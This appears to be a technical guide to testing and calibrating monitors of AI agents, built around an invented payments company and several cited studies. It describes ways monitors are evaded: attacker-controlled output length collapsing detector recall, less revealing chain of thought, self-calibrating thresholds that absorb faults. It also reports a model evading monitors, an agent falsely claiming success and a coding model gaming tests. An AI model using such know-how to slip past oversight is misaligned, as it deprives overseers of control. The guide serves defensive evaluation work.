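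The other signals seem more useful while the agent is still working and the run's final length is unknown. Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with alarms that use only tokens or only steps, setting every threshold to keep false alarms within the same limit. At a 10% limit, CURA caught 41% of failures and each simple alarm caught 34%, a difference of about five failures. At a 20% limit, CURA caught 56%, the step alarm 47% and the token alarm 38%. At a 5% limit, the token alarm was slightly ahead. An ablation that scores only finished runs could lead a company to drop signals that would have warned it earlier.

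CURA mostly caught failures in tasks where the agent struggled for a long time. With the 10% limit, it caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, 2 of 9 in the browser, and none of the 5 in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed usually ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception in any of the runs, so their ablation measures how well the signals detect that an agent is struggling. An agent that obeys the white text in an invoice may make one transfer without difficulty and stop, and these signals would probably miss it.

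### A second agent, with different habits

Kumar and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. It often got stuck in loops and reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs. Repetition predicted its failures fairly well. Returning to an earlier screen had an AUROC of 0.765, repeating an action 0.746, and writing the same thought twice in a row 0.740. Repetition was not among the best signals for the stronger agent, because that agent usually stopped early and reported success.

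The number of output tokens strongly predicted failure in both agents, with an AUROC of 0.802 on the stronger agent and 0.818 on the weaker one. The other signals were less stable. The AUROC for screen changes, for example, fell from 0.741 to 0.696. The researchers conclude that different signals predict failure in the two agents, which is true of repetition but not of output tokens.

The agents' own verdicts differed even more. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although it had a tool for doing so. A monitor that relied on these declarations might have worked on the weaker agent but would have had no signal from the stronger one, and tests on the weaker agent alone couldn't have revealed this.

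Replacing one part of an agent can also weaken the signals. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the stronger agent's plans and the rest of the agent stayed the same, the unchanged monitor's AUROC fell to 0.717.

### A length cue that came from the data

Length, this time of the tools' outputs, was also important in the agent-hijacking study by Abbasi and colleagues. In AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark, attacked runs have shorter outputs than normal ones. Average output length has the largest weight of the behavioural detector's ten features.

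Removing average and maximum output length from the detector lowered its AUROC by 0.112 to 0.221 across the five held-out domains, where the full detector scored 0.79 to 0.90. A detector with only those two features came within 0.053 of the full one. The other eight features therefore add little beyond output length and can't replace it.

This cue probably reflects how the benchmark was made more than how attacks work. Even the harmless steps of attacked runs have short outputs, and a planted instruction in one tool's output would not obviously make other tools return less text. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the language model that generated the data. The same model wrote the runs for all five domains, so the shortcut worked in every one, which helps explain why the behavioural detector did as well on held-out domains as on familiar ones. The detector looked robust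 on the transfer test alone, and an ablation was needed to show what it relied on.

Abbasi and colleagues then changed only this cue, the length of the tool output that contained the planted instruction, in each attacked run. With the threshold unchanged, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined detector, which uses tool counts and behaviour, and from 68.2% to zero for the sequence detector. Recall for a third detector, which uses a numerical summary of each step's text, fell less, from 79.6% to 53.1%. Length is a poor basis for an alert because the attacker writes the planted text and so controls how long it is. The researchers measured only the effect on the detectors' scores, and the edited attacks might be less likely to succeed against a real agent.

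The cue is reversed in AgentDojo, where ranking runs from longest average output to shortest gives an AUROC of 0.558. Learning on AgentDrift to treat short outputs as suspicious would therefore slightly hurt a detector's performance on AgentDojo, which may partly explain why the behavioural detector scored only 0.48 there.

The payments company can look for such reversals by computing the AUROC of each signal alone in every setting for which it has labels. A signal that scores 0.80 on invoices and 0.35 on payroll is informative in both settings, but a monitor trained on invoices will interpret it in the wrong direction on payroll. If such a signal has a large weight, removing it will probably lower the monitor's score on the source data, and the company may have to accept that.

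Hiding every tool name in AgentDrift lowered AUROC by about 0.09 for both the prompted monitor AlignmentCheck and the combined detector, but probably for different reasons. The combined detector counts calls to tools it saw in training, so it would work just as well if the tools had numbers for names, as long as the numbers stayed the same. AlignmentCheck has no such counts, so it probably loses the meaning of the names. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent calls a tool named "send_money", the mismatch is clear from the name, but it wouldn't be if the tool were named "tool_17".

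As with filler text, some of AlignmentCheck's drop in score could come from the masking itself. To check this, the company could replace each name with a synonym, such as "transfer_funds" for "send_money". If the score recovers, the monitor was relying on the meaning of the names.

### Replacing a whole monitor with chance

An ablation can also remove a whole monitor from a larger system. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs teams of AI agents by proposing a design, running it and using the results to improve the next one. Its monitor is GPT-4o-mini, prompted to look for nine kinds of failure in the log, such as lost context or weak checking of answers. The monitor's verdicts affect the reward for each design, and its written diagnosis helps shape later designs.

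To test how much the monitor's quality mattered, Yue and colleagues replaced it with a random one. Regardless of what the log contained, the random monitor marked each kind of failure as present 11% of the time and gave a stock sentence as its diagnosis. In a separate experiment, they removed the safety messages. The table gives the percentage of questions that the resulting teams answered correctly, with and without attacks on the agents. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH is a set of maths problems.

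| Feedback during design | MMLU | MMLU, under attack | MATH | MATH, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | 83.0 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Random monitor | 81.2 | 79.7 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| No safety messages | 78.4 | 71.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 |

Random feedback lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Under attack, removing the messages lowered scores by 10.5 points on MMLU and 8.1 on MATH, and random messages avoided roughly three-quarters or more of that loss. The random monitor may have had a small effect because a warning about weak checking leads the system to add checks, which are useful under attack whether or not the warning was true. This seems more likely than Yue and colleagues' explanation that the system combines feedback from many runs. Combining feedback can cancel out a noisy monitor's errors, but a random monitor has no correct signal to recover.

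The researchers also tried four other ways of monitoring the logs. On MMLU, three of them did no better than the random monitor, with or without attacks. Small differences here mean little. Most of the reported scores are consistent with a test of 153 questions, and if the test was that size, the random monitor's 2.6-point loss under attack is a difference of four questions.

The original monitor may still be able to recognise failures. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.9% of 900 judgements, but if real failures were as common as the 11% used for the random monitor, a monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed on 89%. The experiment shows that the accuracy of the finished teams is a poor measure of the monitor's accuracy, so a developer who tested only the whole system could replace a good monitor with a useless one and hardly notice.

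Removing a component therefore tests something different from replacing it with a random version. If the payments company finds that fewer bad payments go through when its monitor is on, the reason could be that staff check more payments, regardless of which ones the monitor flags. To measure how much the monitor's selection of payments helps, the company could compare its alerts with random alerts at the same rate in a test environment.

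To evaluate CURA, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 failed tasks and had a stronger model step in whenever CURA raised an alarm. The stronger model stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't also have the stronger model step in on randomly chosen runs, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right runs and how much from the help itself.

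### Reasoning text

An agent's reasoning can contain evidence that its final report leaves out. In the CURA data, 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Seven of the failed tasks were impossible, but an earlier feasibility check had wrongly passed them. In four of these, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, then deferred to the earlier check, as instructed, and reported success.

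CURA searches the reasoning for 16 fixed phrases, such as "try again" and "going in circles". It doesn't look for statements like these, and "infeasible" isn't one of the phrases. The average failed run had 25.6 sentences containing the phrases, and the average successful run had 3.5. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the gap, but the averages per ten calls to the model still differed about threefold, at 3.47 and 1.06.

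The gain of 0.003 from CURA's reasoning signals therefore measures what a few crude signals add to length, not how much a monitor could learn by reading the reasoning in full. The researchers also gave a classifier a numerical summary of the text, but this lowered its AUROC from 0.748 to 0.738. They attribute the drop to having only 71 failures to train on. A prompted monitor doesn't need to be trained on failures, so it might have made better use of the same text.

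OpenAI tests the value of reasoning text with prompted monitors that differ in what they can read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary on the release of GPT-6 Astra, quotes OpenAI's description. One monitor reads the model's inputs and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, but not its actions. Others read the actions, alone or with the reasoning. OpenAI uses the first monitor's recall to measure how monitorable a model's chain of thought is.

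Invented figures help to show why it's useful to have all three monitors. Suppose they have the same false-positive rate and these recalls:

| What the monitor reads | Recall on the old model | Recall on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning only | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 73% |

Adding the reasoning to the actions raises recall by 20 points on the old model but by only 3 on the new one. The new model's actions are as revealing as before, so recall falls because its reasoning reveals less. A company using only the monitor that reads both would see recall fall from 90% to 73% without knowing why. It might conclude that the new model's misbehaviour had become harder to recognise, and work on better ways to analyse actions.

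OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to do so. The card includes an independent review by the UK's AI Security Institute, which, according to The Stack, found Astra's reasoning more opaque to monitors than that of earlier models.

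This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be, but if the flags came from a monitor that relies partly on reasoning, some of the drop could be due to lower recall on Astra. Suppose recall was 80% on Sol and 60% on Astra, with no false alerts. Half as many flags would then mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third rather than by half. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI could compare the models on actions alone, or have people review a random sample of runs that received no flag.

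Adding the model's reasoning to a monitor's input can also make the monitor worse. A monitor that reads only actions might flag a payment because the account doesn't match the supplier's record. If it also reads a plausible explanation that the supplier has changed banks, it may let the payment through. A model can invent such an explanation after making the decision, without intending to deceive. The company should therefore check that a monitor with both inputs does better than one with actions alone. It should compare them at the same false-positive rate, because extra text could raise recall just by making the monitor flag more actions of every kind.

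*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites three 2025 studies, led by Baker, Arnav and Guan, as evidence that access to reasoning often improves monitoring substantially. The paper doesn't treat these studies as contradicting the cases where reasoning misleads. Developers train a model's reasoning to help it reach good answers, so the text helps a monitor when that training happens to preserve the information the monitor needs.

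Anwar and colleagues measure how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the output that follows. They have the model answer the same prompt several times, then compute the probability of each output given its own reasoning and given the reasoning from every run in the group. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the output, the measure is

information = ln(probability given its own reasoning ÷ average probability over all the reasoning in the group)

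Suppose there are four runs, and an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the information is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 whichever reasoning the model reads, the information is zero, and reading the reasoning wouldn't help predict the output. This test is similar to shuffling a signal between runs, but it checks whether the watched model's output, rather than the monitor's score, depends on the reasoning.

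In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to use shorter reasoning, as developers do to save money. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. Over 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. Further training that rewarded informative reasoning recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The drops are small, and the ratings don't measure detection rates, but the reasoning became less useful to a monitor even though nobody was trying to hide anything from one.

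Another experiment measured detection directly, using a small coding model that cheated on 86% of its programming problems by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Its reasoning rarely revealed the cheating, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of it, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. After the same kind of further training, the model cheated on 27% of problems, and the unchanged monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The two recall figures therefore cover different sets of cases, and some of the gain could come from a change in how the model cheats, as well as from more informative reasoning.

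The method also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, it made both monitors that read reasoning and probes that read activations better at predicting unsafe behaviour.

When a company buys its agent from a vendor, reasoning text can therefore become more or less useful with each release, even if the company doesn't change its monitor. The payments company could stage the same attacks on every new version and run the monitor on actions alone, on reasoning alone and on both. If reasoning added 20 points of recall on the last version and adds only 3 on this one, the company needs other evidence to make up the difference, such as the bank's record of each payment.

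## Thresholds, rare events and the decision to deploy

Most of the transfer and ablation results so far are AUROCs, which measure how well a monitor ranks runs. The payments company's staff see only alerts, which depend on the ranking, the threshold chosen on familiar runs, and how rare bad runs are. A monitor can keep most of its AUROC in a new setting and still flag far too many runs, or almost none.

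### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores rank bad runs above good ones in the new setting, but the monitor raises alerts using a threshold fixed in the old setting. A log format that halves every score can therefore stop the alerts without changing the AUROC. An upward shift causes false alerts instead. Suppose good runs on the old host have scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, bad runs score between 0.5 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.45. If the new host's longer logs add 0.2 to every score, the AUROC is still 1.0, but the monitor now flags half of the good runs.

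Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector that uses a numerical summary of each step's text. Its AUROC was at least 0.904 in every held-out AgentDrift domain. They had set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacked training runs. The false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains but rose to 10.6% when they held out the web domain. When they held out banking, recall fell to 35%. The threshold was too low for web and too high for banking, so no single adjustment made in advance would have fixed both.

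Unfamiliar tools can damage both the ranking and the threshold. As Abbasi and colleagues hid more of the tool names, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, because its learned weights give runs without known tools higher suspicion scores. The sequence detector's rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, but when they trained it with dropout, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

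Thresholds can also fail because the harmless examples used to set them were tidier than real prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the watched model. A threshold set on an equally small sample of real users' prompts gave fewer false positives, so using a larger sample of Dolly prompts probably wouldn't have helped much.

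Moving a threshold to new data sometimes does much less damage. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), spam classifiers had thresholds meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. After a change of email collection, the worst reported rate was 2.1%. In *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions, the risk stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 moves between datasets and reached 15.5% in the other. It had been well below the limit on the original data, which left room for it to rise. A company can leave a similar margin, but a stricter threshold also misses more bad runs.

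### Precision when bad runs are rare

Suppose a monitor scores N sessions, and a share π of them are bad. With recall R, it flags πRN bad sessions. With a false-positive rate F, it also flags (1 − π)FN good ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192 when every tool was known. If 200 of 10,000 sessions (2%) are attacked, it flags about 154 of them, along with about 1,882 of the 9,800 good sessions. Its precision is then 154 ÷ 2,036, or 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, there would be about 250 false alerts for each true one.

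Precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. With the attack rate still at 2%, Abbasi and colleagues calculate a precision of 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless runs are hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little unless the developer states both the attack rate and the mix of harmless runs.

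Even a monitor that transfers well can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor that ranked AgentDojo runs well without training on them, has its own rule for raising alerts. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of the successful attacks and 17.3% of the good runs, so its precision would be 0.096 if 2% of runs were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of the good runs, and its precision would be 0.320. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the good runs, and its precision would be 0.054.

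The formula also gives the false-positive rate that a company needs. At least half of the alerts are correct if

F ≤ πR ÷ (1 − π)

With a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 80%, F can be at most 0.81%. Halving the prevalence roughly halves the limit.

Developers who monitor a lot of traffic need much lower false-positive rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own staged attacks. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. A monitor with a 2% false-positive rate would have raised at least 200,000 false alerts. OpenAI also says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this is weak evidence of high recall, because employees may miss the same cases as the monitor.

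False alerts can interrupt work as well as take time to review. At OpenAI, the highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false-alert rate that is tolerable when alerts only go into a review queue could make such a system unusable.

### Resetting the threshold

The simplest fix is to score runs from the new setting that people have checked and found harmless, then choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. This doesn't require examples of misbehaviour. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tests the method on models that process images and text. When the target false-positive rate was 5%, thresholds carried over from another dataset gave rates of up to 79%. Resetting them on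 known harmless examples from the new dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration. The paper cautions that these results don't guarantee the false-positive rate on future data.

Resetting the threshold corrects the false-positive rate but may greatly reduce recall. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real users' prompts to Llama 2, the false-positive rate fell from 23.6% to about 5%, but average recall over 12 families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

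The average also hides attacks that the detector almost never caught. On Llama 3, the AUROC for one attack family was 0.918, but recall was 0.2%. These figures are compatible. If every attack scores above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. For the same family on Llama 2, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. In that case, a company could catch far more attacks by accepting a small increase in false alerts, but it would need labelled attacks to know that.

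At a stricter 1% false-positive rate, no detector that reads model internals averaged more than 41.6% recall over the 12 families, although the highest average AUROC among them was 0.962.

If nobody has labelled any sessions from the new host, the company can try to keep the old alert rate instead. Suppose the monitor used to flag 3% of sessions. The company scores a batch of unlabelled sessions from the new host and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 3% of them. If nearly all the sessions in the batch are good, the false-positive rate will be close to 3%. But this procedure doesn't check whether the bad sessions are among those flagged.

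Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from each held-out domain. The combined detector's false-positive rate had been 50–72%, and the new thresholds lowered its average to 22–31%. For the sequence detector, they also calculated that recall would fall to 12–27% at a 2% attack rate. The procedure limited the number of alerts, but the sequence detector still ranked runs poorly, so most attacks fell below the new threshold.

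Some monitors reset their thresholds continuously. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a rule that moves the threshold a little after every run:

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the monitor raised an alert and 0 if it didn't, α is the desired alert rate and η controls the step size. Each alert raises the threshold and each run without an alert lowers it slightly, so the long-term alert rate stays close to α unless the scores keep drifting without limit. This is true whether or not the alerts are correct.

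Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by 0.3, and η is 0.01. Atarmla proves that the fault causes a total of about 0.3 ÷ 0.01 = 30 extra alerts, however long it lasts. The threshold then catches up, and the alert rate returns to normal. If the payments agent began to misbehave in most sessions, staff would see a short burst of alerts, and then the dashboard would look normal again. A fault that grows slowly may not cause a noticeable burst.

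Atarmla also shows that the difficulty extends beyond this rule. A monitor that must tolerate harmless drift up to a given speed can't reliably detect a fault that drifts at up to twice that speed, because the two can produce the same scores. The company should therefore keep a fixed set of staged attacks and run it after every reset. If recall on that set falls, the new threshold may have been adjusted to misbehaviour as well as harmless change.

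### What CURA's guarantee covers

CURA comes with a statistical guarantee about its threshold. Kumar and colleagues choose a limit α for the false-alarm rate and calibrate on successful runs alone, with a method called Learn-then-Test. The guarantee is

probability that the false-alarm rate is at most α ≥ 95%

The 95% refers to the draw of calibration runs. About one calibration in 20 could still produce a threshold that exceeds the limit.

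The method starts with a very strict threshold and tests progressively looser ones. At each step, it calculates the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true rate were just above α. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. The method stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose the company has 100 good calibration runs and a limit of 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer false alarms would be 2.4%, so a threshold that produces four false alarms passes. The chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%, so a threshold that produces five fails. The observed rate has to be well below 10% because a sample of 100 leaves so much uncertainty about the true rate.

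Lower limits on the false-alarm rate require many more runs. To establish a rate of at most 1%, the company would need at least 299 good runs with no false alarms. Kumar and colleagues had 290 successful runs in total, so they couldn't have certified any CURA threshold at 1%, even if they had used every run for calibration.

The researchers tested the guarantee by dividing the successful runs 200 times into sets for fitting, calibrating and testing the monitor. The false-alarm rate on the test runs averaged 5.6%, below the limit of 10%. It exceeded the limit in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the method allows.

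But the guarantee holds only while new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. When Claude Opus 5 took over the agent's planning, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled at the unchanged threshold. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that each new configuration needs its own calibration. The guarantee would still hold if only the bad runs changed, because calibration doesn't use them. For the same reason, it doesn't cover recall, and even a monitor that never raises an alert would satisfy it.

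### An invented monitor, from scores to a decision

This monitor and its figures are invented. The payments company built it on invoice payments, with one model and the old host. Its AUROC is 0.95 on fresh runs from that setting, 0.90 on payroll, 0.84 on a new model and 0.71 on the new host. Retraining it without the token count lowers the AUROC by 0.04 in the original setting but raises it by 0.06 on the new host, to 0.77. Long runs were a sign of trouble on the old host, but the new host writes long scripts for routine payments.

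The company assumes that 1% of sessions are bad and applies the original threshold to 10,000 sessions in each setting.

| | Home | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 15% |
| Bad sessions flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Good sessions flagged, out of 9,900 | 198 | 1,485 |
| Total alerts | 278 | 1,545 |
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A monitor with a precision of 0.04 can still be worth using. If checking an alert costs $10 and catching a diverted payment saves $20,000, the company would spend about $260 on checks for each payment it catches. The more immediate problem is staff time. At ten minutes per alert, staff would need 46 hours per 10,000 sessions in the home setting and 258 hours on the new host. If they had only 50 hours, they could check 300 of the new host's 1,545 alerts. With a random selection, they would find about 12 of the 100 bad sessions.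 They might also get less careful after dozens of false alerts in a row.

The assumed prevalence matters as much as the change of host. If only one session in 1,000 is bad, precision at home also falls to 0.04. Staff could still handle the alerts, of which there would be about 208, but only eight would be correct. The company could estimate the real prevalence by having people check a random sample of sessions, including ones the monitor didn't flag. Until then, it should report precision for a range of prevalences.

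The company compares four options for the new host. The last row uses the within-target control, which the company trained on labelled runs from that host. This control has an AUROC of 0.92.

| Option on the new host | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor and threshold | 60% | 15% | 1,545 | 0.04 |
| Raise the threshold | 15% | 2% | 213 | 0.07 |
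| Remove the token count and reset the threshold | 25% | 2% | 223 | 0.11 |
| Retrain on runs from the new host | 70% | 2% | 268 | 0.26 |

Recalibrating brings the number of alerts within budget but leaves 85 of the 100 bad sessions undetected. Someone who looked only at the dashboard might think the problem was solved, because the alert rate would be close to its old level.

Removing the token count helps, but not enough. The company can also avoid the loss of 0.04 on the old host. It knows which host each session ran on, so it can keep the original monitor there and use a different version on the new host. It still needs fresh runs from the new host to confirm the gain.

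The within-target control suggests that the new host's logs contain enough evidence for a useful monitor, so retraining is worth the effort of staging and labelling more attacks. However, the same security team staged the attacks behind the control's 70% recall, so the company should also test the retrained monitor on attacks staged by other people. It would also need to test the monitor on another held-out host before claiming that the new version works on hosts in general.

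Based on these figures, the company should use the monitor for invoices on the old host and reject it for the new one. Until a retrained version passes its tests, the agent should make no payments on the new host, or a person should approve every payment to an account that isn't in the supplier's record. The decision is less clear for payroll and the new model, because AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.84 are encouraging but don't measure how well the old threshold would work. The company should measure recall and the false-positive rate in both settings, reset the threshold if necessary, and use the monitor only where both measures are acceptable. If the agent moves to payroll and the new model together, the company should test that combination separately.

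A different company could reasonably decide otherwise. If the agent could make a catastrophic and irreversible transfer, 80% recall might be too low even on the original host, and the monitor would be only one of several controls. If the new host would otherwise have no monitoring, catching 25% of bad sessions might be better than nothing, as long as nobody relaxed the other checks because a monitor was running.

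### What the test report should contain

Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors that read agents' tool calls. Most of them apply to other monitors too. The right-hand column shows how the payments company could follow each one.

| Recommendation | In the payments company's report |
|---|---|
| Give AUROC together with measures of precision at stated attack rates, with their uncertainty | Precision at 0.1%, 1% and 2%, at the threshold the company will use |
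| Describe the good runs behind every precision figure, and break results down by type | False-positive rates for routine invoices and for genuine new suppliers; recall for each kind of attack |
| Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split with many new tools | Coverage on the old host and the new one |
| Fix thresholds without test data and show how they behave on each test set; use dropout if tools may be new | Recall and false positives in every held-out cell, before any recalibration |
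| Include a simple content baseline, and edit cues that attackers control | A word-count classifier, and attacks with longer or shorter emails |
| Pair each claim about transfer between benchmarks with a within-target control, and state how failed attacks are labelled | The control's score in each new setting, and the label for runs where the agent ignored the planted instruction |
| Test untrained and ready-made monitors in the same way, including their own alert rules | The vendor's monitor, at its default setting and a stated attack rate |

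One measure they recommend, prevalence-weighted average precision, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It averages the precision at every possible threshold for a chosen attack rate, weighting each value by the recall gained at that threshold. At a 2% attack rate, the combined detector scores 0.232 and random guessing about 0.022. The measure allows a fair comparison between test sets with different shares of attacks, but a company still needs the precision at its own threshold to plan its staffing.

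Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend reporting where the calibration data came from and the false-positive rate on realistic traffic. They recommend giving recall separately for each family of attack, at a strict false-positive rate such as 1%, because an attacker needs only one family that the monitor misses.

The report should also include the ablation results for each setting, the exact versions of the monitor, watched model and host, and the rule for deciding whether the monitor passed. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether the system in use is still the one the company tested.

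### When to test again

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) concerns systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. It allows developers to change the model, documents, score or threshold repeatedly under a single false-alarm guarantee, provided they calibrate and certify each new version before using it. The payments company can likewise treat each of these changes as a reason to retest before using the new version.

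| Change | What to test first |
|---|---|
| A new release or a fine-tuned version of the watched model | Staged attacks and checked good runs from the new version |
| New tools, permissions or log format | Canaries, tool coverage, then recall and false positives |
| A new task or a new kind of misbehaviour | A transfer test on that task or misbehaviour |
| A new monitor model, prompt or set of signals | The old logs, then live runs if the monitor can block actions |
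| A new threshold | Recall on the fixed set of staged attacks |
| A missed incident or a new attack method | The incident, new variations of it and all the older attacks |

Without notice, a vendor may update a model or its harness, or suppliers may begin sending longer invoices. The company can look for such changes by comparing recent scores with the ones it used for calibration. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the control of agents' tool calls, measures this shift with total variation distance and finds that fixed thresholds exceed their limits more often as the distance grows. It recommends recalibrating when the distance approaches the point where the old threshold would exceed its limit, rather than after every small change.

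To calculate the distance, the company can group the scores into ranges, add up the absolute changes in each range's share and divide by two. Suppose 70% of good runs used to score below 0.3, 28% between 0.3 and 0.6, and 2% at or above the threshold of 0.6, and the shares are now 60%, 32% and 8%. The distance is (10 + 4 + 6) ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points. The false-positive rate can't have risen by more than that, and in this example it rose by 6 percentage points, from 2% to 8%.

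The company would usually have to calculate this on unlabelled runs, so a shift could come from harmless changes or from more misbehaviour. Staff should read a sample of the runs whose scores have changed before anyone resets the threshold. Otherwise, like a self-adjusting monitor, they could treat a fault as normal.

The last row of the table includes the older attacks because fixing one weakness can create another. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored malicious prompts with examples resembling an attack it had missed. On Llama 3, recall for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for the targeted attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.
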